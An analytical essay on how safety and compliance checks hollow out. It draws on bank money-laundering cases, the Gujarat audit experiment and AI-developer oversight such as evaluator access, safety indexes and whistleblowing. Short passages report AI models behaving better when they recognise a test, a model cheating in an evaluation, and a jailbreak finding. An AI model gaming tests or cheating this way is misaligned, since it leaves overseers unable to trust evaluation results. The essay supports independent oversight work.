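| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 1.0 million | 1.25 million | 1.6 million | 2.0 million |
| Budget for checks | $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Spending per session | 30 cents | 24 cents | 19 cents | 15 cents |
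| Coverage | 60% | 48% | 38% | 30% |
| Harmful share just below the threshold | 5% | 9% | 15% | 22% |
| Median review time | 11 minutes | 9 minutes | 6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Alerts reviewed | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Backlog at end of quarter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The board sees only the budget, the alerts and the backlog. All three have been steady for a year.

The manager responsible has an explanation for most of the other warning signs. The manager says that the software still checks 600,000 sessions a quarter, and that the growth in sessions came from a spelling feature that can hardly hurt anyone. Reviewers are also said to finish sooner because a new tool summarises each case. If this is true, the falls in spending per session, coverage and review time are all harmless. The inspector can check the claim about the spelling feature against the billing records in an afternoon.

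But the explanation doesn't account for the rise from 5% to 22%. That figure comes only from sessions the software monitors, so growth in an unmonitored feature can't affect it. The rise is also harder to excuse because reviews got faster. If the median is close to the average, reviewing 6,000 alerts took 1,100 hours in the first quarter and 400 in the fourth. If a tool really saved those 700 hours, the company had time to lower the threshold and review the harmful cases beneath it. Either the reviewers are hurrying, or the company used the saved time for something else while more harmful cases went unread.

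So the decisive sign is a rising harmful share below the threshold combined with a falling review time. The fall in coverage may make matters much worse, since unmonitored sessions rose from 400,000 to 1.4 million, but we can't tell without sampling them.

The inspector still has to rule out chance and stricter reviewers. If the company sampled 100 cases each quarter, the rise to 9% in the second quarter could easily be chance, because the standard error of the difference is about 3.6 percentage points. The rise reaches 10 points by the third quarter (standard error 4.2) and 17 points by the fourth (standard error 4.7), so chance is a poor explanation. To test for stricter reviewers, the company can mix the cases from the first and fourth quarters, remove the dates and have two people judge them again.

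Misuse may also have increased because fraudsters discovered the product. In that case nobody weakened the checks on purpose, but the company still provided less review time when it needed more.

The most urgent repairs are cheap. At $50 an hour, restoring the 700 hours of reviewing costs $35,000 a quarter. If 2,000 sessions fall just below the threshold each quarter, reading each one for 11 minutes costs about $18,000 and finds about 440 harmful sessions, or roughly $42 per harmful session. Together, the two repairs add 18% to the budget. Restoring coverage to 60% would mean checking twice as many sessions, so the company should first sample the unmonitored ones to see whether they contain much harm.

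### Why one sign is rarely enough

Suppose that 10 out of 100 companies have hollowed-out checks, and that a warning sign appears in 90% of those 10 and in 30% of the sound companies. An inspector who relies on this sign alone will suspect 36 companies, of which nine, or one in four, have hollowed-out checks. If the inspector suspects only companies that show two independent, equally good signs, about half of the suspected companies will have hollowed-out checks. With three signs, about three-quarters will.

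Combining warning signs works only if they are independent. Spending per session and coverage both fall when a harmless feature grows, so a fall in both is little more evidence of a problem than a fall in one. The harmful share below the threshold and the review time have different innocent explanations, so together they are much more informative.

At least five of the ten measures already looked bad at TD in January 2018, when the launderer who favoured the bank for its permissive rules began moving money through it. These were spending, coverage, the age of the newest scenario, below-threshold testing, and a regulator's finding from 2013 that was still open.

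TD pleaded guilty almost seven years later. A consultant also noted in 2018 that TD's threshold testing took twice as long as the industry average. A test that slow and laborious is an obvious candidate for cutting.

The 30% for sound companies in the calculation above remains a guess, because the public record covers only banks that the authorities caught. The most telling sign also varied between companies. It was the below-threshold results at U.S. Bancorp, the backlog at Block, and the breaches of written limits at Credit Suisse.

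### When staff have targets to meet

A measure becomes less reliable once someone's bonus or reputation depends on it, a problem economists call Goodhart's law. Suppose a company requires a median review time of ten minutes. A team can meet this requirement by spending ten minutes on 51 of every 100 cases and five seconds on each of the other 49. The inspector should therefore also check what share of reviews took less than a minute.

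Most of the other measures are just as easy to improve without improving the check:

| Target | Easy way to meet it | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| No old alerts | Close them unread | Thousands of closures on the last day of the quarter |
| High coverage | Count a session as checked if the software read its first message, or leave a product out of the total | The total doesn't match the billing records |
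| A new rule every quarter | Add one that nothing can trigger | It has never raised an alert |
| Low harmful share below the threshold | Sample further down, where cases are milder | The score range of the sample has moved |
| Few exceptions | Loosen the condition before the release | The condition changed after the test results arrived |
| No overdue findings | Extend the due dates | Original dates differ from current ones |
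| High spending on safety | Relabel customer support or ordinary IT security | The total rises but the number of reviewers doesn't |

This can happen even when staff are honest. People who have to shrink a backlog will naturally start with the cases they can close quickly and leave the difficult ones for later.

AI models can distort a measure too. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that some models behave better when they recognise a test. A developer that judges such a model by its test results may reward it for recognising tests.

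A company can limit the damage by having someone outside the checking team calculate the measures from raw logs. It can also pair measures that conflict, such as review speed and the share of planted cases that reviewers catch, since hurrying speeds up reviews but usually lowers the catch rate. Definitions should stay fixed. If the company has to change one, it should calculate the measure both ways for a year, so that nobody can present the effect of the new definition as an improvement in the checks.

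### What outsiders can see

Investors, customers and journalists can track only a few of the ten measures. System cards show which tests a developer has added or dropped and sometimes mention exceptions, and the press reports when senior safety staff leave. The backlog, review times, below-threshold results and reporting gap remain confidential unless a court, a regulator or an employee makes them public. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that meaningful assurance requires independent access to non-public technical and organisational information, while most outside assessments still rely on public information and products.

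The broadest recent assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July with evidence up to 3 June. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The grades for risk assessment, which covers testing, and for information sharing are the most relevant here:

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ |
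| OpenAI | C | C+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | B− |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F | D |
| xAI | F | D− | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | F | F | D− |

Eight of the nine companies got a higher grade for sharing information than for assessing risks, which is a reason not to treat openness as proof of good testing, although the two grades are based on different indicators. The experts also found that almost no company had independent outsiders review its safety tests, and that none had run controlled trials to measure how much its flagship model helps people do harm.

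The institute's survey revealed details that would otherwise have been hard to find. Google DeepMind said it had made "very minor fine-tuning changes" to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests, which the model card's summary did not mention. OpenAI said outside testers had again finished only after the model was broadly used inside the company. It also said testers need its approval to publish pre-release results. It pointed out that METR had published a report after such a review and said that the review had not changed its conclusions.

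Only five of the nine companies answered the survey, and the institute can't verify their answers. It also can't always tell a secretive company from a careless one. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the edition for which it returned no survey, so the missing survey may account for part of the fall. But the experts also criticised xAI's published material for, among other things, omitting any data on how well its models can do AI research.

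Changes in the grades should be interpreted with similar caution, because the institute added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. The companies' written promises are easier to compare over time. The institute found that Google DeepMind and Meta, like OpenAI and Anthropic, had weakened their pledges to pause development if a model became too dangerous. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), this suggests that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a durable replacement. A weaker promise is a fair warning sign, but it doesn't show that the company is testing less.

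Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) shows how a change of method can distort a trend. This university research centre scores AI companies on 100 kinds of disclosure. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but the two scores are not directly comparable because the centre had made several requirements stricter. The earlier rise, from 37 to 58, was also affected by a change of method. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the accompanying paper, attributes much of it to letting companies submit information they had not published before.

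Some narrower comparisons from the same project are more dependable. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. The index also covers misuse incidents, enforcement of usage rules and protection for whistleblowers, which are all useful to an inspector. But none of its 100 indicators measures how old the backlog is or how long a review takes, so a company could get a perfect score even if its reviewers approved cases without reading them.

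Outsiders can also test the products. On 1 December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones, while still answering harmless ones. A day later, Whitehead's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (2026) reported on a tracker of how models behave as agents, in which models with openly available weights did worst. Repeating such a test on the same product every quarter can show whether its refusals are getting weaker.

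These tests measure the model, but they can't show whether anyone reads the alerts. With the company's permission, a researcher could test that by opening 20 ordinary accounts, staging harmless imitations of fraud and counting the days until the company reacts. The reviewers must not know which accounts are involved. If the typical reaction time rose from two days to three weeks within a year, the researcher would have good evidence of a growing backlog without seeing any internal records.

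## Protections that held up and protections that failed

U.S. Bancorp had most of the usual protections against checks weakening over time, even while it capped its alerts. An employee validated its monitoring software, a compliance chief supervised the work and had a reporting line to the top of the bank, and branch staff had a form for reporting suspicious customers. Court filings show how such protections fail but contain little evidence about which ones work. Better evidence on that comes from an experiment with pollution audits in India and from comparisons of many companies.

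### Validation by a colleague

As early as 2008, the OCC recommended that U.S. Bancorp have its monitoring software independently validated. The bank produced a validation, but in 2010 the OCC objected that it was not independent and asked for another.

As late as 2013, according to the Department of Justice, the employee who managed the software was still writing the validation himself. He asked a colleague to read the report and confirm that he had read it, but told him this would not be "making any representation that you are validating anything". The employee expected the regulator to eventually insist on outside auditors, who would cost at least "tens of thousands" of dollars. Until then, he told the colleague, "you are sufficient". The bank's excuse to the OCC was that it was about to upgrade the software, but it didn't do so until 2014.

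The bank saved very little this way. From 2015 it spent more than $200 million on better controls, about 2,000 times the price of a $100,000 validation. An honest validation would not have prevented most of that expense, because the bank needed more investigators anyway. But a competent outsider would almost certainly have noticed that the tool produced about 500 alerts a month regardless of what customers did.

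An AI company makes the same mistake if the engineers who built a monitor also write the report on its accuracy and a colleague approves it without reading it. Anyone who relies on such a report should find out who ran the tests and whether that person could have published a bad result.

### Consultants who changed their reports

Outside reviewers can also fail as a check if the client can influence what they write. Deloitte Financial Advisory Services worked for the New York branch of Standard Chartered, a British bank, in 2004 and 2005. Before sending its final report to the state's regulator, Deloitte removed a recommendation aimed at rooting out money laundering, mainly because the bank objected, according to the International Accounting Bulletin. In 2013 Deloitte agreed to pay $10 million and to take no new consulting work at state-regulated banks for a year. It said it had entered the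 agreement voluntarily (Associated Press' *Regulators say Deloitte unit agrees to 1-year ban* (2013)).

A second consultant, Promontory, reviewed Standard Chartered's transactions with countries under US sanctions. The New York Department of Financial Services (2015) concluded that Promontory had lacked independent judgment in its reports. Promontory paid $15 million and gave up some new work for six months. It said it remained committed to integrity, according to Fox Business's *NY state bank regulator, consultant Promontory reach settlement agreement*.

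The case against Promontory is less clear-cut than the penalty suggests. The Export Law Blog, which argued that the regulator was overreaching, described wording changes that the bank's outside lawyers had requested. Clients normally comment on drafts, and some of their corrections are right. But someone who reads only the final version can't tell which changes corrected errors and which were concessions to the client.

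Deloitte's settlement included an inexpensive remedy for part of this problem: it required the firm to record every recommendation that its bank clients failed to adopt (Better Markets' *Deloitte Pays New York $10 Million Penalty, Halts Service* (2013)). An evaluator of AI models could go further by publishing every change a developer asked for and explaining why it accepted or refused each one.

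A compliance monitor with different loyalties from the consultants got a different result at the same bank. The regulator ordered Standard Chartered to engage the monitor in 2012, and the monitor found failures in transaction monitoring that the bank had not disclosed. The bank paid another $300 million in 2014. The comparison is rough because the monitor and the consultants examined different things in different years.

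### The Gujarat experiment

Far stronger evidence comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, its most polluting factories have had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, who visits three times and measures air and water pollution. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested whether a different arrangement would produce more honest reports.

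The ordinary scheme had many rules. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, and an audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year. An audit firm could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and it could lose its certification for an inaccurate report. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable.

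Low audit prices explain much of this. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480), while a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000. Many auditors could not have taken all the measurements for what they were paid, and the researchers concluded that they often hadn't.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in and around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a reformed scheme, which ran in 2009 and 2010:

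| | Ordinary scheme | Reformed scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | By the plant | At random |
| Payment | By the plant, about 24,000 rupees | From a central pool, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Rechecks | No regular rechecks | Engineering colleges remeasured 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, fees from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 6% |

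The researchers also measured honesty in the ordinary scheme by sending the same colleges to a sample of its plants towards the end, without warning the auditors. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit, where they would attract little attention. *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013) reports that 59% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys, but ordinary audits cited only 7%.

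Some audit firms worked under both schemes at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms reported more truthfully under the reformed rules than under the old ones, so the improvement can't have come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The factories also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research centre behind the study, puts the reduction at 28%. The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for large violations. Honest reports might have achieved much less if nobody had acted on them. At TD Bank, for example, auditors accurately reported many problems for years, but the bank didn't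 fix them.

The experiment has limits. The researchers tested all the changes together, so nobody can tell how much random assignment would have achieved without the rechecks or the higher fee. Under either scheme, about three plants in ten submitted no audit report in a given year. Chimney emissions are also easier to measure than a bank's controls or a model's honesty.

Being paid by the client also seems to distort judgement in finance. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more where the first agency probably had more business at stake.

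### More inspections, and a reform without rechecks

A company under criticism often promises more checks of the same kind. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013) also reports a test of this approach in Gujarat. The researchers hired recently retired staff of the regulator, which roughly doubled ordinary inspections at half of the plants, from two to four a year. The extra inspections led to more citations, but pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

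That analysis was preliminary, and a small real effect is possible. Duflo and colleagues thought the extra inspections had so little effect because penalties were still several steps away. Their result suggests that an AI company may gain little from doubling its safety reviews if it doesn't change what happens after a bad one.

Gujarat's regulator approved the audit reforms in 2012 and introduced them in 2015, after a court agreed. Software now assigns the auditors at random, so neither the factory nor an official can choose them, and fees are fixed. But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) found that the regulator had still not introduced the on-site rechecks. Officials continued to examine the reports themselves.

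They gave no reason. 3ie, which funded the study, suggests the cause may have been a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors. Once written, software can assign auditors at almost no cost, but rechecks need skilled people every year. A former official said that the regulator had adopted the "practicable" suggestions and kept the rest for later.

The missing rechecks probably weaken the reform, because without them a factory can still pay its randomly assigned auditor for a favourable report. If each reading has a 20% chance of being rechecked, an auditor who falsifies ten readings has about an 11% chance that none of them is rechecked (0.8¹⁰). With no rechecks, the auditor is caught only if an official notices something odd on paper. If a recheck costs as much as the original reading, rechecking one reading in five adds about 20% to the cost of measurement.

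### Who lets the AI evaluators in

Outside evaluators of AI models, such as METR and AISI, depend on developers for access rather than fees. The British government funds AISI, and METR relies largely on donations. In most cases the developer decides whom to invite, which version they receive and how long they may test it. An evaluator who publishes something embarrassing may worry about the next invitation, much as an auditor in Gujarat worried about the next contract.

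Developers have used their control over outside testing. Anthropic gave AISI only three working days with one model, and OpenAI required testers to get its approval before publishing pre-release results.

Evaluators have still published awkward findings, such as AISI's jailbreak for GPT-5.5 and METR's report of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol. These are good signs, but outsiders don't know what evaluators left out or softened. The researchers in Gujarat could measure the auditors' bias only because a second team remeasured the same chimneys.

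A comparable scheme for AI might work as follows:

1. Developers pay into a common fund in proportion to their revenue.
2. A body outside the developers draws an evaluator from a list of qualified teams, at a fixed fee that covers proper work.
3. The evaluator receives the final model for an agreed minimum time and may publish its findings. The developer can ask it to remove only details that would help an attacker.
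4. A second team repeats a random fifth of the tests.

The second step is difficult because few teams in the world can test a frontier model for dangerous hacking, whereas Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms. Choosing at random from three candidates is still better than letting the developer choose freely, but it doesn't increase the number of experts. The fourth step also needs care because two teams may disagree about a model's honesty if they wrote different tests, whereas two laboratories that measure the same chimney should get similar numbers. The second team should therefore repeat the first team's tests and regrade the original answers, and write new tests separately.

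*The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) gives another reason to bring in outsiders. Most members of a developer's red team are adults with technical jobs, and they test for failures they can imagine. A prompt a security researcher recognises as manipulation may look like ordinary conversation to a child. On this argument, a developer of a companion chatbot needs a child psychologist among its testers even if its staff are completely honest.

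Williams and Scurrell also point to aviation, medicines and financial auditing, where companies can't simply certify themselves. These precedents show that outside checks are feasible in dangerous or highly commercial industries. They are weaker evidence that the checks work, since companies usually choose and pay their financial auditors, the same arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

### A risk chief with standing

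Many companies put one senior person in charge of risk. This can help if that person has the authority to stop a profitable activity, but a company can also give someone the title without that authority.

TD Bank's officer for its American anti-money-laundering (AML) programme had relevant credentials and was formally responsible for the programme's budget and staffing. But according to the Department of Justice filing, the officer needed the global AML chief's approval for the annual budget and every hire. The officer also believed that problems with the monitoring technology were someone else's responsibility. U.S. Bancorp, by contrast, appointed a lawyer with no AML experience as compliance chief in 2007, and that lawyer soon appointed another lawyer with no AML experience as AML officer.

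Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied standing more systematically. They examined 72 listed US bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, which held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. For each year they built an index from six facts:

- whether the company had a chief risk officer;
- whether that person was an executive officer;
- whether the person was among the five best-paid executives;
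- how the person's pay compared with the chief executive's;
- whether an independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance;
- whether that committee met more often than average.

They compared this index with "tail risk", the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. For a typical company this was 4.7%. A company one standard deviation higher on the index had a tail risk 5% to 13% lower in the following year, depending on the method, or about 4.1% to 4.5%. In the crisis years of 2007 and 2008, companies that had scored higher beforehand also had fewer bad loans and better profits.

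Having a chief risk officer can't alone explain these differences in the crisis, because by 2008 every company in the sample had one or someone in an equivalent job. In 2009, fewer than half had that officer among their five best-paid executives.

The study can't prove that strong risk chiefs made banks safer. A cautious board may both avoid dangerous loans and pay its risk chief well, in which case caution explains both. There is some evidence for this. Banks with heavy share price losses during the Russian crisis of 1998 had weaker risk functions over the next decade, and they did not strengthen them more than other banks did. Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this by comparing each bank with itself over time. Their further tests suggested that changes in a bank's appetite for risk were not the whole explanation, but they admitted that the two explanations were very hard to separate.

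A later study, *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019), used a change in the law to better isolate the effect of risk oversight. After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act required listed bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to also have a chief risk officer. The study compared banks that had to make these changes with banks that already complied, and banks just above each threshold with banks just below it. It found that neither the committee nor the officer reduced risk, and one method gave weak evidence that appointing a chief risk officer increased it.

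These results conflict less than they seem to. The later study tested only whether a bank had a risk chief, while the index also measured rank and pay. A bank that appoints a risk chief only to satisfy the law may well give that person little power. The later result also applies mainly to banks near the size limits. Both studies measured swings in share prices, which are only an indirect measure of the harm that a neglected safety check might do.

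Who a bank's risk chief reports to may matter too. Schmid, Aebi and Sabato found in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* that banks whose risk chief reported directly to the board had better share returns and profits during the crisis than banks whose risk chief reported to the chief executive or someone else. This is another correlation, and it comes from only one crisis.

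Appointing a chief risk officer can even do harm. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), by Dobbin and two co-authors, argues that such appointments encouraged banks to buy new and risky derivatives, partly because trading desk managers policed their own behaviour less. Pernell, one of the co-authors, told the University of Toronto that a senior risk post signalled to everyone else that someone was already handling the problem.

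The same thing could easily happen at an AI company. Once it appoints a head of safety, product managers may stop asking whether their own features are dangerous because that is now another department's job. To avoid this, the company can keep each product manager answerable for harm from their product and give the head of safety the power to overrule them. An outsider can judge that power from facts such as whether the head of safety can hire without the product side's consent, who sets their bonus, and when they last stopped something that would have made money.

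### Direct access to the top

In 2013 the OCC's chief examiner encouraged U.S. Bancorp's chief executive to speak with the bank's new chief compliance officer and new AML officer. In a blunt draft presentation, the two officers warned of "manipulation of system output through use of alert caps" and of missed suspicious activity reports. They also explained that similar problems had led the OCC to act against other banks.

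The former compliance chief reviewed the draft first. The bank had promoted him in 2010, but he still oversaw the AML programme. He removed the references to alert caps, added good news about the programme and made other flattering changes. He had also discouraged the new officers from removing the caps or telling the OCC about them, claiming that the OCC already knew.

The bank had an examiner who asked the right question, two officers willing to answer it, and a meeting with the chief executive. One manager with a stake in the answer could still keep the most important fact, the caps, out of the slides. The officers could have mentioned them aloud, but employees rarely contradict a superior in front of the chief executive.

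In February 2014, a new OCC examiner who had once worked at the bank found evidence of the caps. The new AML officer and the OCC, which was frustrated with the former compliance chief's answers, both took their concerns to a newly appointed chief risk officer. By June, the risk officer had brought in outside lawyers to investigate, and the bank had taken the AML programme away from the former compliance chief. It is impossible to tell whether the risk officer would have acted as quickly without the OCC's pressure, but he had not been part of the earlier decisions, which probably made it easier for him to act.

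Direct access to the board costs almost nothing, so a tight budget doesn't justify removing it. It fails when a manager in between can edit the message or controls the speaker's bonus. An AI company can have its head of testing meet the board's risk committee every quarter without other executives present. The head of testing should send the directors the original report, and managers who disagree can attach comments. Directors still need enough knowledge to understand what they are told, since TD's boards received many audit findings and apparently missed how serious they were.

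### Staff who speak up

Employees often know that a check has been weakened long before anyone else does. In December 2012, the new AML officer at U.S. Bancorp emailed the former compliance chief about the weak monitoring of Western Union transfers. The former chief dismissed the concerns and reprimanded him for putting them in an email. Anyone who heard about the reprimand would have learned to raise problems only in conversation, which leaves no record.

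At Danske Bank in Denmark, a warning reached the right people but took years to have its full effect. In 2008 the bank decided that moving its Baltic business onto the group's computer systems would cost too much, so its Estonian branch lacked the monitoring used in Copenhagen. In December 2013 Howard Wilkinson, who ran the bank's trading unit in the Baltics, wrote to managers at headquarters and accused the branch of knowingly dealing with criminals. He had noticed that a British company with large payments passing through the branch had told the UK's company register that it was dormant.

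Internal auditors travelled to Estonia early in 2014 and confirmed much of what Wilkinson had reported. He left the bank that year. The branch did not finish closing these foreign customers' accounts until around the start of 2016. Bruun & Hjejle, a law firm that Danske hired, estimated in 2018 that about €200 billion had passed through such accounts between 2007 and 2015, and considered a large part of it suspicious. In 2022 Danske pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to forfeit about $2 billion.

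Wilkinson's warning brought in the auditors and eventually helped to end the business. But the managers who received it also had to decide what to do about a very profitable branch. A reporting channel would be stronger if serious reports went to both management and a director, with a deadline for a written answer.

Research on internal reporting is moderately encouraging. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stubben and Welch studied reports that employees of more than a thousand US companies had made through internal hotlines. Companies with more reports went on to have fewer lawsuits and smaller fines. Well-run companies may simply attract more reports, so the hotlines may not have caused the difference. Directors can still use the finding, because it suggests that a hotline with no calls is more likely a sign of frightened or cynical staff than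 of a company without problems.

Speaking up outside the company is much riskier for the employee. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. In about four-fifths of the cases where an employee was publicly named as the whistleblower, the employee claimed to have lost their job, resigned under pressure or been given very different duties. Colleagues who see this happen and keep quiet are acting rationally.

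In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR. He also said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

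Both sides could be partly right. An employee doing honest safety work can still break a reasonable rule about what to share, and a developer has good reason to protect its model weights or the details of unfixed security flaws. Outsiders can't judge the dispute without seeing the messages and the policy.

The three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged other staff from disagreeing openly about safety. If so, this will weaken a safety check even if the dismissals were justified, because employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator will tell it less. OpenAI could reduce this uncertainty by listing in writing what staff may share with each evaluator. It could also have someone outside management review any dismissal of safety staff that involves contact with evaluators. If the company was right, the reviewer could confirm it without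 publishing secrets.

### Strict rules at the counter

The simplest protection is for a bank to turn dangerous customers away by asking who they are, where their money comes from and whose account they are using. The launderer who favoured TD Bank had tried many other banks and found TD's rules the most permissive, which suggests that stricter rules elsewhere had deterred him.

When banks report large cash deposits, they must name the person who made the deposit as well as the account holder. The launderer, Da Ying Sze, went to TD branches with the official account holders and handed over the cash himself, sometimes more than $1 million in a day. TD left his name off more than 500 reports covering over $400 million. He gave the bank's employees more than $57,000 in gift cards, or roughly $1.20 for every $10,000 he laundered there. Five employees helped a second network by opening accounts,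 issuing dozens of cash cards and lifting freezes. That network moved about $39 million to Colombia.

U.S. Bancorp's checks failed with a valuable customer, Scott Tucker. He ran an illegal lending business whose interest rates reached 700% a year or more, and he hid his ownership behind companies that nominally belonged to Native American tribes. The bank rated the accounts as high-risk and required site visits and questionnaires. But its staff visited Tucker's offices in Kansas instead of the tribal addresses on the forms, and accepted company documents from different tribes that were identical except for the tribe's name.

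When one employee raised concerns, her supervisors told her that Tucker and his brother were "okay guys". In 2011 an analyst asked about the brother's unusual withdrawals, but a branch employee was "hesitant to contact this customer due to the valuable relationship". The analyst closed the alert without a report. Tucker's accounts brought in about a tenth of the Kansas City market's profit, or $2 million to $3 million a year. A jury convicted Tucker in 2017.

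A strict rule needs protection from the people who gain by bending it. In an AI company, for example, the sales team should not decide who gets access to a model's strongest hacking abilities. The company can test its approval procedure by having someone apply with forged documents and an implausible story, just as it tests reviewers with planted cases.

Strict rules also protect the company more than they protect the public, because a rejected criminal can go elsewhere. Suppose five AI developers screen applicants independently. Four of them each turn away 90% of fraudsters, and the fifth turns away only half. A fraudster who tries all five has a 67% chance of getting in somewhere (1 − 0.9⁴ × 0.5). If one of the strict developers improves from 90% to 99%, the chance falls only to 64%. If the lax developer improves to 90% instead, it falls to 41%. The strict developer's improvement still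 helps, because it cuts fraudsters' access to its own model by nine-tenths. But the public gains much more from raising the lowest standard, and nobody screens the users of models that anyone can download.

### Ranking by strength of evidence

| Rank | Protection | Best evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Auditors assigned at random, paid centrally and rechecked | Randomised experiment with 473 plants | Another industry; the changes came as one package |
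| 2 | A risk chief with high rank and pay | Comparison of 72 bank holding companies over 16 years | Cautious companies may choose both; the post alone had no measurable benefit |
| 3 | Internal reporting by staff | Comparison of more than a thousand companies; Danske Bank | Well-run companies may get more reports |
| 4 | Direct access to the board | One study of reporting lines in a crisis; U.S. Bancorp | Few cases, and regulators were pressing at the same time |
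| 5 | Strict rules at the counter | One launderer's statement; failures at two banks | Criminals move to laxer companies |
| 6 | AI evaluators whom the developer invites | Several critical findings that they published | Nobody has measured what they miss or soften |

A low rank means that the evidence for a protection is thin, but the protection may still be worth having. Direct access to the board takes a few hours a year, so a company can adopt it without waiting for a better study. The first protection has the best evidence but is hard for a single company to copy, because someone else must assign the auditors and collect the money.

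A developer can still come fairly close. The independent directors on its board, rather than the managers who want to launch, can choose the evaluator. They can sign a contract for several years at a fixed fee, so that the evaluator doesn't lose its next job over one harsh report. They can also pay a second team to repeat a fifth of the tests. Gujarat's experience suggests putting those rechecks in the same contract, since the regulator there postponed them and had still not begun them four years after the reform.

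## What regulators have done

Companies can adopt most of those protections voluntarily, but one determined to save money will not. US regulators have dealt with banks like this for decades by fining them, stopping them from growing, putting conditions on their dividends, sending in monitors and occasionally penalising a manager. The rules for AI companies are much newer and mainly require documents.

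### Whether fines cost more than the banks saved

HSBC paid $1.9 billion in 2012, or about five weeks of its profits. U.S. Bancorp paid $613 million in 2018, most of it to the Department of Justice, according to Paul, Weiss' *U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions* (2018). NYU's Compliance & Enforcement reported that TD Bank's 2024 penalties totaled more than $3.09 billion after the agencies credited some payments against one another.

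The filings don't include how much either bank saved by neglecting its checks, but it can be roughly estimated. U.S. Bancorp had 196 fewer people investigating alerts in 2012 than in 2018. If each additional investigator would have cost $150,000 a year, the bank saved about $29 million a year, or $176 million from 2009 to 2014. TD's saving is harder to estimate, but if a sound programme would have cost an extra $200 million a year for ten years, the bank saved $2 billion.

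| | U.S. Bancorp | TD Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed saving | $176 million | $2 billion |
| Penalties | $613 million | $3.09 billion |
| Neglect pays if the chance of being penalised is below | 29% | 65% |

Both banks lost money by this estimate, but only because the authorities caught them. An executive at U.S. Bancorp who put the chance of a penalty at 20% would have expected the bank to gain overall. Raising that chance to 40% would have deterred the executive as much as doubling the fine.

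The banks also had to pay for repairs. TD spent $507 million on them in fiscal 2025, according to American Banker's *TD has completed 'majority' of US AML remediation* (2025). It spent another $561 million in 2026 and expects to spend $350 million to $400 million next year, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank* (2026). Together with the penalties, the total is about $4.5 billion. To break even, TD would have had to save $450 million a year for ten years, nearly as much as it now spends on repairs. But some of the repair money pays for controls that TD should have had all along, so not all of it counts as punishment.

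### TD's reaction to the U.S. Bancorp case

TD had already received a small fine in September 2013, when the OCC and FinCEN penalised it $37.5 million for failing to report about $900 million in suspicious activity connected with a Ponzi scheme in Florida. FinCEN's director criticised the bank's "poorly resourced and trained staff". TD kept its AML budget roughly flat for most of the following decade.

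In 2018, while discussing another bank's settlement, a TD executive wrongly assured the AML oversight committee that staff were testing below each threshold. TD had stopped those tests because of competing priorities and limited resources. The executive pointed out that the other bank had ignored or discontinued its threshold tests, and said that TD always compared such cases with its own processes to "make sure nothing like this is happening". The Department of Justice doesn't name the other bank, but the date and details fit U.S. Bancorp.

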